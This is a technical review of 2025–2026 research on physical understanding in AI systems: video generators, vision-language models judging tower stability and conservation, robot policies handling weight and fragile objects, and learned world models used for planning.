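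Kneifl and colleagues tested three video generators, using random seeds for which the generator made a ball roll left. Early in generation, they pushed the generator's activations towards the pattern for rolling right. In all three generators, this made the ball roll right far more often than asking for it in the prompt did. Prompting worked for 30% of seeds with Wan, 4% with Open-Sora and 1.7% with CogVideoX. As a control, they pushed activations towards the pattern for rolling left, which never made a ball roll right.

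This is good evidence that the generators use an internal representation of direction. But direction is part of a ball's state, and the ball obeys the same law whether it rolls left or right. Kneifl and colleagues could not steer other quantities. A more revealing test would be to quadruple the internal value for gravity and check whether two balls dropped from different heights both land in half the time.

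## Can vision-language models judge support, stability and physical change?

Vision-language models (VLMs) answer in words, so researchers can show them a tower of blocks and ask whether it will stand. In a test from July 2026, the best model did barely better at this than it would have by always giving the most common answer. Further training makes a model nearly perfect at one tower task, but little of that improvement carries over to similar tasks. The strongest models of November 2026 get most simple picture questions right. When VLMs get these questions wrong, it is more often because they misread the picture than because they reason poorly.

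### When a stack stands

A stack of blocks stands if, at every level, the centre of mass of everything above lies over the contact area below. The centre of mass is the average position of the blocks above, weighted by their mass:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{\sum m_i x_i}{\sum m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the mass of each block and $x_i$ is the horizontal position of its centre.

Two identical, uniform blocks, each 10 cm wide, are stacked. The top block's centre of mass is 5 cm from either end. If the block sticks out by 4 cm, its centre of mass is still 1 cm inside the edge of the lower block, so it stays put. If it sticks out by 6 cm, its centre of mass is 1 cm past the edge and it tips over.

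In a taller stack, all the blocks above each block have to be checked together. Suppose three of these blocks form a staircase, each sticking out 4 cm past the one below. The top block is safe on the middle one, but the combined centre of mass of the top two is 6 cm from the middle of the bottom block. The bottom block extends only 5 cm from its middle, so the top two fall together. *StackGen3D* (2026), a system that generates stable stacks, uses a centre-of-mass rule for simple training examples and a physics simulator to check complicated ones.

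A model that judges a tower from a photograph has to locate the edges well enough to distinguish a 4 cm overhang from a 6 cm one, and it has to combine the blocks correctly.

### Training a model on one tower task

In February 2026, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, tested whether a VLM could learn a general sense of stability from towers. They used simulated pictures of two to four coloured cubes with one cube out of place, and trained small add-ons to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on one of four tasks:

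- judge whether a tower with an off-centre top cube is stable;
- say how far to move the top cube sideways to centre it;
- say how far to move a cube sideways when it starts on the floor beside the tower;
- say how far to move the floor cube both sideways and up, so that it lands on top.

Only one cube is ever out of line, so applying the support rule requires measuring only one distance. A model that can centre the top cube has already measured the distance it needs to judge whether the tower is stable.

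The researchers compared supervised training, in which the model learned to copy correct answers, with reinforcement learning, the study's version of interaction. In reinforcement learning, the model gave 16 answers to each picture and received a reward for each. Training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. A move that produced a stable tower earned $20e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the ideal position. A move that left the tower unstable earned between −2 and 0, and an unusable answer earned −5. For stability judgements, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an unusable one.

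The table shows the average reward after reinforcement learning, followed by the average after supervised training.

| Tested on | Trained to judge stability | Trained to centre top cube | Trained to centre floor cube | Trained to put floor cube on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging stability (maximum 1) | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.60 | −0.26 / 0.51 |
| Centring top cube (maximum 20) | 10.6 / 12.2 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 0.0 / −0.1 | 0.8 / −0.2 |
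| Centring floor cube (maximum 20) | −0.4 / −0.4 | −0.2 / −0.3 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 5.4 / 19.3 |
| Putting floor cube on top (maximum 20) | −0.7 / −0.8 | −0.5 / −0.6 | 3.7 / −5.0 | 17.3 / 19.9 |

Both methods worked very well on the task the model had trained on, but neither transferred reliably to the other tasks. The clearest failure was in transferring between the two centring tasks, which differ only in how far away the cube starts. A model that centred the top cube almost perfectly scored below zero with the floor cube, so it had not learned a general link between distances in the picture and the numbers it had to give.

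Some of the low scores reflect the format of the answers more than poor physical judgement. The model trained by reinforcement learning to give two numbers gave unusable answers to 5,770 of the 10,000 yes-or-no questions about stability, but 74% of its usable answers were correct. The best result for transfer to stability judgements, 0.79, overstates what the model learned from centring cubes, because the original Qwen3-VL already judged these towers better than chance.

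The models trained to judge stability did even worse on 100 photographs of real wooden towers, getting 60% right after reinforcement learning and 59% after supervised training. Both scores are below the human average and, with so few photographs, hard to distinguish from guessing.

### Does interaction teach physics?

Many psychologists argue that children learn how objects behave by handling them, and some AI researchers suspect that models lack physical understanding because they only watch. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues therefore expected reinforcement learning to generalize better than supervised training, but it showed no consistent advantage. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to centre the top cube, reinforcement learning produced no meaningful transfer, while supervised training slightly improved the model's judgments of stability.

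These results count against the simplest version of the idea, that trial and error with a reward is enough. They are weaker evidence about richer kinds of interaction. A child who places a block too far out sees it tip, but this model gave one answer, received one number as its reward and never saw the tower fall. In another version, the model saw the results of two earlier moves before choosing the last one. It learned that task, but the skill did not transfer even to the single-picture version. The model had not chosen the earlier moves itself, so it still had no chance to try something and see what happened.

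Two further experiments with an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, suggest that a model can keep something useful from one task when it is trained on another. In the first, a model that had learned to centre the top cube needed less extra training to judge stability than the original model did. With 100 additional supervised steps, it reached 78% to 84% if the first stage had been supervised and 59% to 75% if it had used reinforcement learning. In the second experiment, the model learned two tasks in succession. With reinforcement learning it could still do both, but with supervised training it soon got worse at the first. Even the reinforcement-trained model could not do a third task that combined elements of the other two.

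The study leaves open whether larger models would generalize after practising many tasks in varied scenes. Its models were also compressed to save memory, and training changed only small add-ons. Reinforcement learning can produce a good specialist. *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation* (2026) describes it as the key to a model whose brick structures scored perfectly for stability in simulation. General-purpose models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed at the same task. The perfect score, like the near-perfect scores on the cube tasks, shows success on the task used in training, which is easier to achieve than transfer.

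### Newer models on real towers

*ViSTR-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on filmed objects without training them for the task. In 117 videos of Jenga towers, the model had to predict whether the tower would remain stable after someone removed a block. People were right 94.4% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.4 with thinking mode on, was right 67.5% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 65.0%, only three videos fewer.

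Several models scored exactly 65.0% or 35.0%, the two scores a model gets by giving the same answer every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 42.7% with the video and 43.6% with only the text of the question, so the video did not measurably help. With instructions that broke the task into steps, it scored 58.1%, still below the 65.0% it would get by always giving the most common answer.

Models also did badly at pick-up sticks, where they had to predict whether removing one stick would disturb the others. The best model scored 57.8%, while always giving the most common answer would score 54.2% and people scored 98.8%. These models date from early 2026 or before and are no more reliable here than the VLMs that judged physics violations in *Principia*.

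### Coins, straws, water and playdough

Some physical judgements are about what stays the same. Pouring water into a taller glass raises its level but doesn't change the amount. Psychologists refer to understanding this as conservation, and the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget made it a classic test of children's thinking.

Luo, Li and colleagues adapted the test for VLMs in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (March 2026). They filmed 192 videos in which someone spreads out a row of coins, moves a straw, pours a liquid or reshapes a lump of playdough. Each has a matching control in which the quantity does change, because the experimenter adds a coin, changes the length of an extendable straw, leaves some liquid in the first glass or keeps some of the playdough in one hand. The model receives 3 to 16 frames and chooses whether the quantity is the same, larger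 or smaller.

The study covered 112 models. The table shows results for the four with the highest average scores, one very small model, and a group of six people who answered a sample of the questions.

| | Quantity unchanged | Quantity changed | Both videos in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 43.9% | 41.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | 83.0% | 46.4% | 38.2% |
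| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 35.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 37.2% |
| InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO | 96.4% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

Without the controls, the small InternVL model would look better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It nearly always answered that the quantity was the same.

Random guessing would get both answers in a pair right one time in nine, or about 11%. Luo and colleagues instead treat 33.3% as chance for a pair, which is the chance of guessing one answer correctly. Against the 11% level, the leading models got useful information from the videos, though far less than people did. Most of the others did not, as 82 of the 112 models scored below 10%.

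To find out where the preference for "the same" came from, the researchers tested 62 models with blank white images in place of the video frames. The models chose "the same" in roughly 70% to 86% of cases. With the real conservation videos, they chose it only about 60% of the time, even though it was correct. The wording of the question was therefore enough to suggest the answer, and seeing the footage often led models to choose a different one.

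Showing the model more frames did not reliably improve its performance, and asking it to first describe what happened reduced its accuracy on coins and straws. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose internals the team examined, wrong answers of "the same" coincided with unusually strong attention to the first frame, as if the model had not updated its representation of the scene.

The leading models in the study date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. A model could also solve the coin and straw tasks without understanding change, by counting the coins or comparing the straws in the last frame, so a wrong answer may be a failure of vision.

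### Are the errors in seeing or in reasoning?

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models for *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The strictest score counts a group as correct only if the model answers each variant correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

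The best five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict measure, where scores are inevitably lower because one mistake fails a whole group of 16 answers. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2, in ninth place, fell from 93.4% to 73.7%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been random, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that it almost always got wrong.

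Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. The two most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Extra reasoning improved these skills only slightly. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. On average across the 18 models, more effort raised scores by 13.8 percentage points on commonsense and physical reasoning and by 1.9 points on counting objects.

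This is good evidence that visual perception is a major weakness, but only indirect evidence about physics. Only 4 of the 136 groups test physical reasoning. More than half of the questions include a picture, which by itself makes visual errors more likely to dominate. The team also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned the causes of the errors even though it was one of the models tested. However, a second model agreed with it in 84% of cases and found almost the same share of visual errors.

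Vision scores also depend heavily on which questions a test includes. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.8% on a single try in Kelly and colleagues' test. It scored 65.6% on *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), also from November, even though one correct answer in three tries was enough. It was the best of eight models, with 84.0% on tracing lines but only 27.5% on counting. Su and colleagues had removed questions that models already found easy, and some of the counting looks laborious even for a person, such as a question whose correct answer is 106 rings. They caution that a wrong answer could come from misreading the question, faulty reasoning or a grading error.

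### Physics in words and physics in pictures

A model can solve a physics problem from text and still fail when it has to work from an image. *Lost in Perception* (2026) compared performance on university physics problems with and without image input. When they had to work from images, individual models failed on 13.6% to 46.1% of the problems they had solved from text alone. Since the models could already do the physics in these problems, the added difficulty came from the images.

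Luo and colleagues also gave 12 models a definition of conservation before each question, but the models still missed most of the real changes in quantity. Adding written descriptions of the videos didn't balance their answers. Models still tended to say that the coins and straws were unchanged, but switched to saying that the amount of water or playdough had changed. Another model wrote the descriptions, so they may have left out the detail that mattered, such as an extra coin.

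A model may misdescribe a picture even when the necessary information has reached its network. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained simple probes on Qwen3-VL's activations and could read both the stability of a tower and the position of its top cube before the model had been trained on towers. The stability result is weaker than it seems, because a few pixels along the middle of these pictures are enough to predict the answer. Still, the original model judged stability much less accurately than the probes did, so at least some of its errors arose after the visual information had entered the network. Language models also leave objects floating in scenes they write as code, and poor vision can't explain those errors because the models set every position themselves.

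## Do robot policies adjust to an object's weight, friction and fragility?

Most robot policies handle heavy, slippery and fragile objects much as they handle any others. In simulated tests from October 2026, most policies lifted a full container with the same motion as an empty one. In almost every attempt that moved an egg, the gripper pressed hard enough that the egg should have broken. The networks hold some information about weight and fragility, but little of it affects how the robot moves. Policies that use touch sensors do better, because the sensors can detect a load that a camera can't see.

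### Why completing a task proves little

Researchers usually rate vision-language-action models (VLAs) by task success, the share of attempts that end with the object in the right place. *Position* (Chen, Manchester and Chen, June 2026) argues that this number cannot show physical understanding. It divides a VLA's job into a semantic part (working out what the objects are and what the instruction means) and a physical part (choosing a movement that suits the object's mass, friction and shape). A robot that puts a milk carton on a shelf may have allowed for the carton's weight, or it may have repeated a movement from training that works for most cartons.

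They argue that current VLAs rest on an untested assumption:

$$\pi(a \mid z^{\text{sem}}, z^{\text{phys}}) \approx \pi(a \mid z^{\text{sem}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $a$ its action, $z^{\text{sem}}$ the semantic information and $z^{\text{phys}}$ the physical information. The assumption is that a policy given the object's identity and the task can choose the right movement without separate information about weight or friction.

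To test whether a robot policy adjusts to a physical property, a researcher has to keep the task the same and change that property so that success requires a different action. The researcher could use two identical-looking milk cartons, one full and one empty. But if the same firm grip works for both, success doesn't show whether the robot took weight into account.

Common benchmarks rarely test whether policies adjust to an object's weight, friction or fragility. *Flow2Act* (2026) lists viewpoint, lighting, wording and layout among the factors varied in LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of the simulated benchmark LIBERO, but does not list mass or friction. Scoring can also be unreliable, as *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found in an audit of seven benchmarks. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. A policy knocked the bottle off the table,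 the bottle rolled into the target area, and the software counted a success. In another task, a policy scored 21 percentage points lower than a faster approximation of itself, but 5 points higher after the auditors corrected the objects' unrealistic masses.

### What pictures and text can teach about weight

Chen, Manchester and Chen also make the stronger claim that training on images and text cannot teach a model about mass or friction, however large the model or dataset, because the data never show what happens when someone acts on an object. This is true of the two identical cartons, since no amount of training would let a model see whether a closed carton is full. But it is too strong as a general claim, because an object's name and appearance often predict its weight. For example, people write that bricks are heavy and sponges are light. A VLA also goes on to train on robot recordings,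 which show some consequences of actions, such as a cup tipping over when an arm pushes it.

*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, October 2026) labeled the physical properties of objects in two collections of robot recordings by asking GPT-4.1 which of two named objects was heavier, more fragile and so on. On a set of objects with known weights, GPT-4.1's answers were about 84% accurate. It was given only the objects' names, so it must have learned a good deal about typical weights in training.

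Xu then trained linear probes on the activations of seven VLAs, including Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. Each probe had to order pairs of unfamiliar objects by a property such as weight, so chance was 50%. Using the activations for the words that name the object, the probes were right about 69% of the time for both weight and fragility, and about 80% for both price and how noisy the object typically is. Xu also found that the probes beat chance by more on category and material than on weight, but that comparison is less fair because chance is lower on questions with several possible answers.

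Training on robot data had mixed effects. Probe accuracy on the object's name was 8 percentage points lower for weight and 10 points lower for fragility than in the VLMs the policies started from. Accuracy on the camera image was 8 points higher for weight and 3 points higher for fragility. The VLMs therefore already held information about typical weight before robot training, contrary to the strong claim. But a probe could get many of these answers from an object's size or material.

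### Lifting a container that has become heavier

To see whether weight affects behaviour, Xu made containers in LIBERO heavier without changing their shape. LIBERO gives every object a tenth of water's density, so its milk carton weighs 31.7 grams. Xu's full carton weighed 308.9 grams.

A closed carton looks the same whether it is full or empty, so Xu described it as full in the instruction: "pick up the full carton of milk and place it in the basket". In two control instructions, Xu called it a "carton of milk" and an "empty carton of milk", and left its original weight unchanged. For open mugs and bowls, Xu added visible coffee or soup and kept the instruction the same.

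Six policies attempted 23 tasks, 20 times in each version. When the instruction said "full" and the container was heavier, success fell from 71% to 12% for SmolVLA and from 81% to 49% for OpenVLA. Most of this drop came from the wording, since every policy's success rate with the full container was at most 8 points lower than with the "empty" instruction. When the container was heavier and its contents were visible, success fell from 93% to 74% for π0-FAST and from 90% to 77% for π0.5. Xu did not test visible contents at the original weight, so these drops could come from the container's changed appearance, the added weight or both.

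People tend to lift heavier objects later and more slowly. To look for a similar adjustment, Xu compared the policies' commands in the ten steps after the gripper closed:

$$R = \frac{\bar{d}_{OX}}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{d}_{OO} + \bar{d}_{XX})}$$

$R$ is the average difference between an attempt at the original task and an attempt at the changed one, divided by the average difference between repeated attempts at the same version. An $R$ of about 1 means the change affected the commands no more than repeating the task did. The table shows $R$ for vertical movement.

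| Policy | Reworded, original weight | "Empty", original weight | "Full", heavier | Visible contents, heavier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| π0.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| π0-FAST | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.33 |
| SmolVLA | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 0.98 |
| VLA-JEPA | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| OpenVLA | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

The three exceptions were not sensible adjustments to weight. SmolVLA lifted more slowly whenever the wording changed, even when the instruction called the container empty. π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted faster when the container's contents were visible, the opposite of what people do.

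The closed containers were not a strict test by Chen, Manchester and Chen's standard, because the extra weight reduced success so little that the usual lift must often have been good enough. Xu also measured planning more than reaction. Three of the policies plan 50 steps at a time, and for these Xu used only attempts in which the robot had planned the lift before it gripped the object. The result shows that words and visible contents did not lead to a suitable plan, but it does not show how those policies respond once they are carrying the load. Xu suspects that the training demonstrations partly explain the result, since they mainly record whether a task succeeded and may favour one way of lifting everything.

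### Moving an egg without breaking it

Fragile objects make a stricter test, because a grip that works for a wooden block can ruin an egg. They also give the policy a fairer chance, since it can recognize an egg by sight. But the usual simulators treat objects as rigid, so a simulated egg survives any grip. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *ManiPhysicsBench*, got round this by calculating the damage afterwards:

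1. The policy attempts the task in an ordinary simulator, which records where the gripper touched the object and how hard it pressed.
2. A separate physics program models the object using published material properties, such as the strength of eggshell. It increases the force at the recorded points until the object would break or permanently deform.
3. If the recorded force is above that threshold, the grasp counts as damaging. A single damaging grasp makes the whole attempt unsafe.

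Park and colleagues tested ten public policies on SimplerEnv, a simulator built to evaluate policies for real robots. The table shows the six objects that were easiest to damage. Safe success means completing the task without a damaging grasp.

| Object | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 45.0% | 0.8% |
| Boiled potato | 60.0% | 0.8% |
| Strawberry | 55.0% | 9.2% |
| Paper cup | 33.3% | 3.3% |
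| Portion cup | 23.3% | 1.7% |
| Cherry tomato | 73.3% | 65.0% |
| Average | 48.3% | 13.5% |

Cherry tomatoes accounted for about four-fifths of the safe successes, and without them the 13.5% average would be about 3%. The egg percentages come from 120 attempts, of which 54 moved the egg and one did so safely. On LIBERO, twelve policies averaged 12.3% for task success and 1.9% for safe success.

Newer policies were not consistently gentler. On SimplerEnv, GR00T N1.7 completed 62.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.6% for GR00T N1.6. The safe success rate also rose, from 9.7% to 15.3%, but the share of completed tasks that left the object undamaged fell from 41% to 24%. On LIBERO, π0.5 had a safe success rate of 2.8%, compared with 11.1% for the older π0. Neither this benchmark nor Xu's study included a policy from Google DeepMind.

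#### Why the gripper closes all the way

A likely cause is the way developers label the training data. Many training pipelines reduce every gripper command to "open" or "closed". The grippers in these tests move towards a commanded width, and they press harder the further an object keeps them from reaching it. In simplified form,

$$F \approx k\,(w_{\text{object}} - w_{\text{target}})$$

where $F$ is the force, $k$ is a controller setting and the two $w$ terms are the object's width and the commanded width. Suppose an egg is 45 millimetres wide. A command to close completely leaves a gap of 45 millimetres, while a command to close to 40 millimetres leaves a gap of 5 and produces about a ninth of the force. A policy that has only ever trained on "open" and "closed" has had no examples of the gentler command.

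The recorded commands fit this explanation. Park and colleagues let the policies output any width, but most commands were close to fully open or fully closed. The overall pattern was similar for eggs, cherry tomatoes and walnuts, although these objects break at very different forces.

Park and colleagues then replaced some of the labels. They used GPT-5.6 Luna to find fragile objects in a collection of robot recordings, calculated a suitable closing width for each, and retrained the policy QwenGR00T. On the six objects in the table, safe success rose from 13.9% to 25.0%, but task success fell from 70.8% to 38.9%.

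Nearly all the improvement came from one object. Safe success with the boiled potato rose from 0% to 58.3%, while no attempt with an egg, paper cup or portion cup was safe before or after retraining. The new labels did not distinguish between paper and plastic cups, which may explain part of the failure. The retrained model also differed from the public one in its training data and method, so the labels may not fully explain any improvement or decline.

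The retrained policy still closed the gripper almost completely on a slippery ice cube, so it had not learned to grip everything weakly. It succeeded in 58.3% of attempts with the ice cube, compared with 50.0% for the public version. This test is one of the few here that deal directly with friction, and it used only one object.

No real object broke in any of these tests, and Park and colleagues have not checked the damage predictions with a real robot. The model of the egg did predict the breaking loads measured in separate eggshell experiments to within 8% to 21%. The scores also depend on the controller setting $k$ and on the assumption that the gripper has silicone pads, and they leave out damage from drops and knocks. The clustering of the gripper commands is firmer evidence, because it does not depend on the damage calculation.

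### Carrying a heavy load

A heavy object can also pull the robot's arm off course. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, simulated this by adding errors to the arm's joints whenever the gripper held something. Success on LIBERO fell from 97.0% to 44.1% for π0.5 and from 91.1% to 42.3% for π0. When fitted to a real arm carrying 1 kilogram, their error model reproduced how the arm's errors grew after it picked up the load. But the benchmark's settings may not correspond to 1 kilogram, so the scores do not show how well these policies would carry that weight.

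In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) made objects 100 times heavier without changing their appearance. Five policies still succeeded in 55% to 63% of attempts, and the two world action models (WAMs) among them did no better than the three VLAs. The increase is less extreme than it sounds, because LIBERO's objects are so light. The containers in Xu's study started at 5 to 68 grams, and would weigh 0.5 to 6.8 kilograms after the same change.

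The robot does not need a camera to notice that something is wrong, because its joint sensors show that the arm has not moved as commanded. RoboAda uses this information to correct the policy's commands. After each short run of commands, a small model works out what command $\nu$ would have produced the observed movement on a normal robot, and the system compares it with the command $x$ that it actually sent. One of its hypotheses is that the two are related by

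$$\nu = ax + b$$

where $a$ is the fraction of each command that the arm carries out and $b$ is a constant error, such as the downward pull of a load. To get a planned movement $p$, the robot should then send roughly $x = (p-b)/a$. If the arm moves only half as far as it should, $a$ is 0.5, and a planned movement of 2 centimetres needs a command for 4. The system also considers the possibility that nothing has changed, and gives more weight to whichever explanation predicts the next movements best. This keeps it from overreacting to random errors.

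With the much heavier objects, RoboAda raised each policy's success by 9 to 18.5 percentage points, to between 64.5% and 76.5%, without changing the policies. Many of the original plans must therefore have failed only because the arm did not carry them out accurately. RoboAda is useful for heavy loads because it corrects the arm's movement, but it does not teach the policy how firmly to grip.

Lee and colleagues built the correction into the policy by further training a small part of it on the gap between commanded and actual movement. In the heavy-payload test, this raised π0.5's score from 44.1% to 56.8%, but π0's only from 42.3% to 42.8%. The gains were larger on two real arms, and π0.5 rose from 43% to 76% on a new arm. But those arms had ordinary mechanical errors and weren't carrying unusually heavy loads.

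### When a new gripper looks wrong

A policy can fail after a physical change only because something looks different. Hwang, Seo and Won (2026), in *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, separated the visual and physical effects of replacing the gripper in LIBERO. They tested the new gripper's appearance with the old gripper's physics, and the old gripper's appearance with the new gripper's physics. The table shows successes out of 100 attempts.

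| Gripper | X-VLA | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | τ0-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89 | 82 | 94 | 97 |
| New | 0 | 1 | 16 | 13 |
| New appearance, old physics | 0 | 2 | 72 | 49 |
| Old appearance, new physics | 43 | 35 | 29 | 9 |

The new appearance alone made X-VLA and π0.5 fail almost every time. In an ordinary hardware swap, those failures could easily be mistaken for an inability to cope with different physics. GR00T and τ0-VLA lost more performance from the physical change than from the new appearance.

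"Physics" here includes the gripper's length as well as force and friction. The new gripper is 42 millimetres longer, which also puts the wrist camera further from the object. When Hwang and colleagues reduced the gripping force from 140 to about 20 newtons, X-VLA and π0.5 did about as well as before, but GR00T's successes with the old appearance and new physics fell from 29 to 14. None of the policies could compensate by squeezing harder, because they only commanded the gripper to open or close and the simulator set the force.

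The pattern also depended on the gripper. GR00T's performance fell more from changes in appearance with one of the two other grippers tested. When the researchers repeated four of the comparisons, τ0-VLA's result with one gripper reversed, although the original difference was only two successes.

### Adding a sense of touch

The best evidence that robot policies can adjust to weight comes from robots with touch sensors. In *TAP-VLA*, Van der Merwe, Shehab and colleagues (2026) gave a real robot an opaque medicine bottle that weighed 38 grams empty and 422 grams full. The robot had to put the bottle in an orange container if it was full and a blue one if it was empty. The picture and instruction were the same in both cases, so the correct action depended only on weight, and the test meets Chen, Manchester and Chen's standard.

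A version of π0.5 trained for the task without touch did no better than guessing. Giving it the raw images from the touch sensors did not help, and neither did adding a separate network to process them. The robot did better when the system drew the touch readings onto the ordinary camera images as coloured lines at the fingertips. The lines show how far a soft pad on each finger stretches under the object's weight. With them, the robot sorted the bottle correctly in 24 of 30 attempts. It also balanced an object with a hidden, movable centre of mass in 25 of 30 attempts, where guessing would work about a third of the time.

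Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that the lines work because π0.5 can already use camera images, whereas its original training included no touch data. The robot had also trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, so the result shows that a VLA can learn to use weight when weight matters in its training, but not that it would do so in an unfamiliar task.

In *VTLA-RL*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a real robot move a drink can and a milk carton with different weights inside. Their policy, also based on π0.5, took touch images as input and output both a movement and a target force for each finger. The researchers trained it first on demonstrations, then in simulation with objects of varying weight and friction. They then covered the real touch sensors with a slippery film to make heavy objects more likely to slip.

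| Policy | Light (100–150 g) | Medium (500–550 g) | Heavy (650–700 g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch and simulated practice | 100% | 95% | 70% |
| Simulated practice without touch | 90% | 50% | 25% |
| Touch without simulated practice | 65% | 65% | 35% |

Touch made little difference with light objects but a large difference with heavier ones, although each score comes from only 20 attempts. In simulation, the policy's average grip force changed by less than 3% after practice, so it had not simply learned to squeeze harder. In one real attempt, the object began to slip, and the robot opened its gripper, changed position and took hold again. The force averages combine light and heavy objects, so they cannot show whether the policy gripped heavier objects more firmly.

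The practice also rewarded only completing the task, so a policy that crushed the carton but put it in the right place would have received the full reward. *FORTH* (2026) notes the same feature in a wider group of methods, where the policy uses whatever grip strength proved sufficient for the task.

Another approach is to specify how hard the robot should grip. In *VisForce*, Lee and Lim (2026) displayed the current and desired force at each fingertip of a real robotic hand. The hand gripped harder as the desired force increased, and it lifted an egg in 70% of attempts and a toothpaste tube in 80%. This shows that a VLA can control its grip with some precision when its goal includes the right force. In Park and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the policies had to infer that an egg needs a gentler grip than a walnut.

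## Can a learned world model predict what an action will do?

Learned world models can predict the effect of a simple movement well enough to guide a robot arm. In 2025, robots planning with V-JEPA 2 picked up and moved cups and boxes in labs that did not appear in its training data. The predictions are much weaker when the outcome depends on something a camera can't show. In a May 2026 test of nine video generators, changing an object's mass in the prompt changed the outcome correctly only 7% of the time. The data is part of the difficulty, because an object that falls or swings freely moves the same way whatever its mass.

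### Planning by trying out actions in the model

A robot with a world model can compare possible actions before it makes any of them. The robot version of V-JEPA 2 starts from a picture of the present and a picture of the goal, such as a cup standing in a new place. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a loop with five steps:

1. The encoder turns both pictures into internal representations.
2. The system proposes several hundred candidate movements of the gripper.
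3. For each candidate, the predictor estimates the representation of the scene after the movement.
4. The system measures how far each prediction is from the goal, keeps the best candidates, and proposes new ones similar to them. It goes through steps 2 to 4 ten times.
5. The robot makes the first movement of the resulting plan, takes a new picture and starts again.

The plan minimizes the distance

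$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $a_{1:T}$ is a sequence of $T$ actions, $s$ is the gripper's current state, $z$ and $z_g$ are the representations of the present and the goal, and $P$ is the predictor. Engineers call this kind of repeated planning model-predictive control.

The recordings used to train the predictor had no labels for what the robot was trying to do or whether it succeeded. An action was the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening from one frame to the next. Failed grasps were useful too, because the predictor only had to learn what happened next.

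Repeated planning also helps a robot recover from the model's errors. In one test, the correct action was a sideways movement of 10 centimetres, but the model rated a movement of about 5 centimetres best. Because the direction was right, a robot that stops halfway can look again and plan the rest. *AdaJEPA* (2026) also updates the world model after each movement, using what happened. A single small update before each new plan was enough to improve success substantially.

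In June 2025, the V-JEPA 2 team tested the loop on robot arms in two labs and compared it with Octo, an older VLA they had further trained on the same collection of robot recordings. Each score is an average across both labs, with ten attempts in each.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Carry a cup to a position | 75% | 15% |
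| Carry a box to a position | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it in the separate grasping test, possibly because the two tasks used different goal pictures. The paper suggests that carrying an object without dropping it takes some intuitive physics. But keeping the gripper closed might be enough, and the tests did not vary the objects' weight.

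Predicting representations was also much faster than predicting video. Planning one action took four minutes with Nvidia's Cosmos video generator as the world model and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task, although it had only a tenth as many candidate actions to choose from.

V-JEPA 2 needed a lot of help from its developers. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. For pick-and-place, they also supplied two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. With only the final picture, the model would have had to plan much further ahead. Prediction errors build up over longer plans, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With ten options at each step, there are 100 two-step plans but 10 billion ten-step plans.

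### H-JEPA and planning at several timescales

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a planner that sets its own intermediate goals. The work comes from LeCun's company AMI Labs and academic partners. H-JEPA stacks several world models, and a step at each level covers twice as much time as a step at the level below. The top level plans a few long steps towards the final goal. Its first predicted state becomes the target for the level below, and this repeats down to the bottom level, which produces the actual movements.

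Each level has its own internal representation, and training encourages each level to keep the information it can predict over its own timescale. In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" moved through a maze. Its legs moved back and forth many times while its body slowly crossed the maze, so the upper levels lost much of the detail about the legs but kept the ant's position.

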